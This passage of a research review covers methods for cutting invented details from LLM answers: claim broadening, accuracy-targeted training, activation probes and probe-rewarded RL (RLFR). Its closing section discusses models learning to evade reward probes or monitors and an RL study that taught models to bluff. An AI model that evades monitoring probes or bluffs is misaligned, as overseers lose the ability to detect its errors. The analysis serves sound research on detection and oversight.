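N is the number of things of the same kind in Wikidata, a public database, and n is the number of those that fit the claim. Wikidata has entries for 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

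The same calculation works for dates. Suppose a database of 12 million people included 100 born on 24 July 1897, 3,000 born in that month and 36,000 born in that year. The full date would score 0.72, the month and year 0.51, and the year alone 0.36. Giving only the year would therefore keep half the information in the exact date. A plain count of supported claims would not show this difference.

The counts are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access estimate the same quantities for 500 claims. The agent's estimates correlated with the Wikidata values at 0.75, but only about half were within 0.05 of them.

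### Results on five models

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact. They raised the threshold step by step and plotted risk against coverage. A smaller area under this curve means less risk across the levels of coverage. For comparison, they also deleted every claim below the threshold. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100.

| Model | Biographies: deletion | Biographies: abstraction | Reduction | LongFact: deletion | LongFact: abstraction | Reduction |
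|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% | 14.0 | 12.5 | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% | 36.4 | 29.0 | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.8% | 32.4 | 27.9 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.2% | 15.8 | 14.0 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.5% | 30.3 | 27.3 | 9.9% |

Broadening beat deletion in all ten comparisons, by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on LongFact. The largest improvement, 35.6%, is a relative reduction in an already small area, not a drop of 35.6 percentage points in the error rate.

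Part of the method's advantage over deletion is built in. A broader version of a claim is always at least as likely to be true as the original, so replacing claims can lower risk while keeping some information. A harder test is to compare the method with a version in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim freely, without an ordered series of alternatives. The average improvement over that version was only 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on LongFact. One of the published figures behind these averages is doubtful, because the 11.3% improvement given for gpt-oss-20b on biographies lies outside its own confidence interval of 16.4% to 23.0%.

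Prompting alone was less effective than Selective Abstraction. When Goren and colleagues asked models to answer at a level of detail that matched their uncertainty, risk at the same coverage was on average 12.0 percentage points higher on biographies and 9.6 points higher on LongFact. For two of the models, they also put a threshold of 10%, 50% or 90% in the prompt. The results barely changed, so the models apparently couldn't use the number to adjust their answers.

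A developer can use a sample of checked answers to choose the threshold for a target error rate. For each claim in the sample, a program finds the lowest threshold at which the selected version would be correct. If the target is 10%, it picks a threshold high enough for about 90% of the claims. In the tests, the actual error rate was close to the target on average. The trade-off was less favourable when the sample came from LongFact and the test consisted of biographies.

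On ten biographies, the extra steps in Selective Abstraction increased gpt-oss-120b's time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds. At a threshold of 80%, risk fell from 80.9% to 64.2%, and about three-quarters of the information remained. Letting the model reason for longer took 231 seconds and reduced risk only to 79.3%.

### Reliance on the model's stated confidence

Selective Abstraction can broaden a false claim only if the model gives that claim a low confidence score. Goren and colleagues compared several confidence measures on biographies written by gpt-oss-120b. For each, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct claim scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance would give 0.5.

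Confidence stated in words scored highest, at 0.74, but still put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The best measure based on the probabilities of the words in the claim scored 0.69. The probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false scored 0.35, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones. Broadening was still better than deletion when both used word probabilities, with a 26.8% smaller area, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on stated confidence.

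Errors can survive revision, as in gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor. In the original, 69.8% of the claims lacked evidence. Revision at a threshold of 75% reduced that share to 38.2% and kept 68.2% of the information. The revised text correctly replaces a false date of birth with "in the 1890s", but it still says Cukor died on 11 August 1993, when he died in January 1983. The method had no reason to broaden this claim if the model assigned it high confidence, as in the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied.

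Another error survived even though the method did broaden the claim. The original listed *The Diary of Anne Frank* (1959) among Cukor's films, but George Stevens directed it. The revised version still named Cukor as the director and replaced the year with "in the 1950s". Broadening a claim helps only if it affects the part that is wrong, which here was the director's name.

A very high threshold removes more errors but leaves little useful information. At a 98% threshold, risk in the Cukor biography fell to 16.7%, but only 17.9% of the information remained. The text closes by describing him as "an older adult" at the end of his life.

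### Training a model to meet a requested accuracy

Selective Abstraction edits an answer after the model has written it. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to meet the user's accuracy target in its first answer. The user includes a percentage in the request, and the model should give as much information as it can while keeping at least that share of its claims correct.

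To make the training data, Gong and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies, which GPT-4 split into facts. They then asked Mistral whether each fact was true and used the probability that it answered "True" as the measure of confidence. They removed the facts with the lowest confidence one by one until Wikipedia supported the target share of those left, and GPT-4 joined these into a paragraph.

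They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100% and fine-tuned Mistral on 3,302 of the resulting examples. Because the facts came from Mistral's own answers, this training should avoid the harm from unfamiliar facts. The table shows how many of the biographies of 183 other people met each target.

| Version | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
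| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

As in Goren and colleagues' experiment, putting a number in the prompt didn't help an untrained model. Training clearly helped at the strictest target, but at 80% the trained model met the target for only about five more people than the original did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

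The last row also implies that a user who wanted a biography to be at least 80% correct would have done better to ask for 100%. Asking for 100% produced such a biography at least 23.6% of the time, since any fully correct answer also meets the 80% target, while asking for 80% produced one 18.7% of the time. Even at its best setting, the model missed the requested level for more than three-quarters of the people. Average accuracy did rise with the requested level, so the model had learned something from the percentages, but it hadn't learned to treat them as reliable targets.

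Gong and colleagues report that the trained model gave somewhat more information than the original at a similar accuracy, though they describe the two curves as close. One of their definitions of information counts supported facts relative to the length of the answer, while the other counts all facts, including false ones.

Using the probability of "True" to measure confidence may have limited the method. That measure ranked claims worst in Goren and colleagues' comparison, although they tested it on a different model. If it ranked claims similarly poorly with Mistral, the method removed many correct facts from the training answers before it removed the false ones, and the model had no consistent pattern of uncertainty to learn from.

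### When the user needs the exact figure

A true but vague answer looks like a poor response to a request for exact figures. For example, someone who has to enter Earhart's date of birth on a form can't use just "1897".

Whether it is a poor response depends on what the user can do with the broader answer and how much an error costs. Suppose that the exact date is worth one point to the user, the year is worth v points, and a false statement costs one point. With the confidences in the first table, the expected values are:

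exact date: 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

year: 0.92 × v − 0.08

The year is the better answer if v is more than about 0.2. For a reader who wants to place Earhart in history, v is easily above that. For the person with the form, v is zero, so giving the year is worse than declining, and the choice is between the exact date and declining. If an error loses three points instead of one, the expected value of the exact date falls to −0.80, and declining is better.

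To test usefulness more directly, Goren and colleagues showed a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 unlabeled pairs of original and revised answers and asked which answer in each pair would be more useful to the person who had asked the question. The model judged each pair three times. By majority verdict, the revised answer won in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

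For GPT-5.2, however, the original answer won 12 times and the revised answer three times, with five ties. In many of the pairs that the revised answer lost, the judge found the two about equally correct but the original more detailed, more complete or better organised. Twenty pairs are few, but the result suggests that broadening is less useful when a model makes few errors, because it then removes mostly correct details. GPT-5.2 also had the largest reduction in area on biographies, so a better score for risk and coverage doesn't guarantee a more useful answer.

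The prompts in this test asked for biographies and general explanations, not exact numbers. Users who ask for exact numbers might object more strongly to the revised answers, but none of these studies tested that.

One reply to the objection is that a gap can be useful if the answer marks it. If the answer is "Earhart was born in 1897, but I'm not sure of the exact date," the person with the form knows what to look up, whereas they would have no reason to check an invented date. This reply is convincing for marked gaps, but Selective Abstraction doesn't mark them. Its final prompt instructs the model to write coherent text using only the selected claims, so a reader who sees "born in the 1890s" can't tell whether the model lacked a date or left it out for brevity. Goren and colleagues recommend disclosing the use of abstraction when the stakes are high.

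A model could also combine a broader claim with a hedged one, as in "born in 1897, possibly on 24 July". The date gives the reader something specific to check, and the year is still useful if the date is wrong. But none of the three studies tested hedges such as "possibly" in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* includes one such hedge in its reasoning examples but doesn't measure its effect separately.

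### OpenAI's stated norms

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version lists trying to avoid errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). According to thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version made expressing uncertainty a guideline and avoiding factual errors a user-level rule. Guidelines have the lowest authority in the ranking set out in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so a user's request for exact figures could more easily override the guideline to express uncertainty than the rule to avoid factual errors.

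OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. The revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when a user asks for the wedding date of two people who never married. It also adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already behave this way perfectly.

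OpenAI also treats too much hedging as a fault. When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it announced fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. To remove only the unnecessary caveats, a model must distinguish reliable details from doubtful ones, and its stated confidence is an imperfect guide to which details are reliable.

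## Can a detector trained on the same questions catch and correct invented details?

Selective Abstraction is limited by the confidence a model states. A detector can instead use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it writes. To learn which activations accompany invented details, the detector needs many labelled examples of both true and invented details. Answers to questions that provoke fabrication contain both.

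For *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues added the detail instruction to every LongFact++ question and collected 76,849 answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. The average answer contained about 65 checkable details. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, found support for 42 of them, marked 15 as unsupported and could not settle the other eight. Across all the answers, it marked more than a million details as unsupported and about three million as supported.

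### How a probe scores each token

The simplest detector that Obeso and colleagues trained is a linear probe. It takes the activations h from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. The result p, a number between 0 and 1, estimates how likely it is that the token belongs to an invented detail. This calculation is tiny compared with the model's own, so the probe can score an answer while the model is writing it.

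The labels apply to whole details, which can be longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. If training treated every token in the phrase as invented, the probe would learn to give high scores to "born in", which is just as common in true statements. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × (error on each token) + ω × (error on the highest score in each labelled span)

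The second term is small for an invented detail if at least one token scores high, and for a true detail only if every token scores low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and later concentrates on the most informative one in each span.

The first term weights tokens inside labelled details ten times as heavily as other tokens, which are far more numerous. This also limits the harm from inventions that the labelling model missed (about a fifth of them in the audit), because the penalty for flagging one is small.

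A stronger version of the probe adds LoRA adapters, small removable sets of weights, to the layers before it. But the adapters change what the model writes. On a test of general requests, a judge preferred the adapted Llama-3.1-8B to the original only 35.9% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues then trained the adapters with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. This restored the two results to 52.8% and 71.2% and hardly affected detection.

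### Comparison with semantic entropy

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with semantic entropy, an established method that measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. They cut an answer off just before a detail and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations that meant the same thing. If a group contains a share q of the continuations, then

semantic entropy = −Σ q × log(q)

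summed over the groups. Suppose that a model continues "The engineer who built the Orrin lighthouse was" with Thomas Vail four times, Robert Munro three times and a third name three times. The entropy is 1.09, using natural logarithms, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten continuations name Vail, the entropy is zero, even if Vail never existed. Semantic entropy therefore can't detect the consistent, confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied.

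The table gives Llama-3.3-70B's AUC, the measure Goren and colleagues applied to confidence scores. Here it is the chance that an invented detail scores higher than a true one or, for mathematics, that a wrong solution scores higher than a correct one.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
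| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy probably does worse on long answers because a sentence can continue in many true ways. If a model can follow "Bellevue is known for" with five different facts, the entropy is high even though none of them is invented.

Asking the model directly also worked poorly. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models for this task barely helped.

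An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. If a developer sets the cutoff so that the probe with adapters wrongly flags 10% of the true details on LongFact, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 45 true and 15 invented details, it would catch about 11 inventions, miss four, and wrongly flag four or five true details.

The AUC may also overstate how well the probes detect invented details. The same model labelled the training and test data, and Obeso and colleagues count a detail as hallucinated if that model couldn't verify it. A probe could therefore score well partly by recognising obscure details. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in probes for deception. If the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same in every training example, the data can't show which of the two the probe has learned to recognise.

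### Other models and other tasks

The probes behind the TriviaQA result in the table were trained on data that included TriviaQA answers, so that result doesn't test transfer. Obeso and colleagues tested transfer separately, with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained only on long answers were less than 0.05 AUC worse on short answers than probes trained on short ones. In the other direction, the gap was about 0.10, however many short answers the probes were trained on. Short answers therefore don't replace long ones as training data, even though they are much cheaper to label.

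The result on mathematics shows transfer, since the probes were not trained on any mathematics. But on the smaller Llama, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy (0.845 compared with 0.852). Semantic entropy suits these problems because each has a single final answer to compare.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and used it to check text by the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on text by the model the probe was trained on. Probes on larger models did better, and details invented by smaller models were easier to catch.

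A model that is checking someone else's text has no access to the writer's uncertainty, so the probe must be using something else, such as the checking model's own knowledge or the typical wording of invented details. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model "knew" it was inventing something.

Other researchers can reuse the labels, as *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) did to train probes on Qwen2.5-7B. Some errors can be detected before a model starts writing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied models that operate web pages and sometimes choose elements that aren't on the page. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80.

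### Stopping when the score is high

The simplest way to use a detector is to stop an answer when any token scores too high and reply "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with a cutoff of 0.5. The table shows correct and wrong answers as shares of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct: before | Correct: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after |
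|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 9.6% | 54.9% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 2.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 9.9% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, stopping removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point, stopping raises the total score as long as a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point. Obeso and colleagues still consider the loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

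The method is even less suitable for long answers. If an answer contains 15 invented details, a program that stops the model at the first one it detects will rarely let the model finish.

### Correcting instead of stopping

Prasad and colleagues use probes to have the model revise suspect details. They call their method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. It works as follows:

1. A localisation probe finds where each checkable detail begins and ends.
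2. A classification probe estimates whether the detail is unsupported, and a score of 0.7 or more makes it suspect.
3. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the suspect detail, and writes a short passage to that effect.
4. During training, a further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction resolved the error, and this estimate is the main part of the reward.
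5. When the system is in use, a program can insert the passage right after the suspect detail, and the model continues writing from there.

The original Gemma model did poorly at the third step, keeping 39.5% of unsupported details. By Gemini's grading, only 14.7% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 69.4% of its retractions. Because retracting is easier, a model could learn to retract everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore limit the reward for a retraction to about two-thirds of the maximum for a correction, and reduce it further whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total.

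The original Gemma model also judges the passages, and those that are unreadable or too vague earn nothing or lose points. For each suspect detail, training compares the reward of each of 32 passages with their average, as GRPO does with answers.

In one answer, the trained model named the parents of the YouTuber PewDiePie and gave their occupations, then retracted this by saying that it didn't know anything about his parents' names and that the user should check the claim. In another answer, about cardiac arrest, it gave a particular collision at Exit 27 of the I-95 highway as a cause of blood loss. The correction replaced the collision with internal bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini graded it as fixed. A successful correction can thus be a broader statement, similar to those that Selective Abstraction produces.

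Some corrections remove true information. In one case, the model had named two makers of surgical instruments: Listemann, which apparently never existed, and Codman & Shurtleff, a real company in Boston. In its correction, it denied that either had been a prominent manufacturer.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58%. They work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result because it offers customers "interpretable training" and "inference-time monitors" (Goodfire, *Customer Stories*). The table below breaks down the 58% figure, using averages over three runs on LongFact++ test questions.

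| Condition | Unsupported details per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, detector off | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, passages inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after deducting resolved errors | 7.4 | 13 points |

With the detector off, the trained model makes only 10% fewer unsupported claims than the original. The other 48 points of the reduction require the detector to run while the model is writing. A developer who released only the trained weights would lose most of the benefit.

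The 35 points come from the model making fewer unsupported claims in the rest of an answer after a retraction is inserted. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to patterns in the text so far. The original Gemma model's hallucinations also fell by about 31% with the detector and inserted passages but no RL, so training accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points.

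The number of checkable details in the answers fell only slightly, from 63.6 to 59.1. But Prasad and colleagues, unlike Obeso and colleagues, don't count unverifiable details as hallucinations. If the model replaced some false details with ones that Gemini couldn't check, this would look like an improvement.

The detector caught 56% of the unsupported details in answers with insertions. The model corrected 22% of the caught details, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%. The model also almost never maintained a true detail that the detector had flagged by mistake, whereas the original model maintained 29% to 44% of them. The published reward rules don't reward maintaining a detail, which may explain the change. The detector raised only about one such false alarm per answer, and the 58% already accounts for the damage.

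Inserted passages also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court decision, the model first corrected a detail of the case. It later wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case at all, then alternated between describing it and retracting its descriptions.

Readers might also find the insertions annoying. Many begin with "actually, let me check that", which is as empty as the claim of verification in the Bellevue reasoning. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, but those answers had no insertions. The test therefore shows that training didn't harm the model's ordinary writing, but it didn't measure whether readers would like the corrected version.

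### Sampling more corrections, and the cost

The 58% reduction also includes the effect of best-of-32 sampling. For each suspect detail, the model writes 32 passages. The program finds the most common action among them, then picks the passage with that action that the probe scores highest. Sampling adds very little for the trained model, since the published averages imply a reduction of about 57% with a single passage.

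Sampling helps the original model more. When it wrote one passage, it resolved 17% of the errors that the detector caught, and this rose to 34% when the probes chose from 256 passages. When Gemma itself rated the 256 passages, it was only 22%. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about passage quality that is missing from its written ratings. This fits the poor results Obeso and colleagues got when they asked models about their own sentences.

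Prasad and colleagues also claim that computing rewards with probes is about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini. Each of the first 300 training steps required 32,768 scores. At $35 per thousand web searches, Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about five million details twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 retractions and corrections. If each request cost the same as in the estimate above, the labels would have cost about $58,000, and the saving on a single run would be closer to sixfold. The saving grows if a developer reuses the probes for several runs.

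Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma without RL, using the labelled examples they had collected for the reward probes. Hallucinations fell by 39.4% with inserted passages, but didn't fall with the detector off. This was a single run, but it suggests that the model learned something from the RL reward that it didn't learn by imitating the examples.

### Does training against a probe make it unreliable?

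A model rewarded by a probe could learn to raise its score without correcting anything. The developer would then have a bad reward and might also lose a working detector. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this concern. Their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by hiding errors in its own activations. It can only change what it writes, although it could still learn wording that leads the probes to miss errors.

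Prasad and colleagues' results give some evidence that the model didn't learn to mislead the probes on a large scale. Without insertions or best-of-32 sampling, the share of caught errors that the model resolved rose from 17% to 52%. Gemini, using web search, graded these results instead of the probes, so a model that had mainly learned to mislead the probes wouldn't have improved. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so the test can't reveal errors that Gemini and the probes share. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

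They also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained model's activations. In best-of-32 sampling, the chosen passages resolved about 55% of the caught errors whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen one. This test isn't very sensitive, because a single passage without any selection already succeeded 52% of the time, so even a badly damaged probe might have lowered the rate by only a few points.

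The detector is a better test. It caught 62% of unsupported details in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, and false alarms hardly increased. But its score wasn't part of the reward, so training put less pressure on the model to evade it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models not to exploit flaws in a reward, using a probe's score directly to calculate the weight updates. This substantially damaged the original probe, even when the training had suppressed the unwanted behaviour. A new linear probe fitted after training did work. RLFR doesn't compute updates through the probe, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it shows why the frozen copy matters.

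Ordinary RL can also shift a probe's scores. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to give positive scores to problems with a derivable answer and negative scores to problems without one, then trained the model with RL. In ten runs that taught the model to bluff, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, so the original cutoff misclassified them. But derivable problems scored between +22 and +27, so the probe still largely ranked the two kinds correctly.

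A developer who keeps a detector after further training should therefore check its cutoff on newly labelled answers, and may have to refit the probe. The RLFR run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say a model might learn to evade the reward probes with more training.
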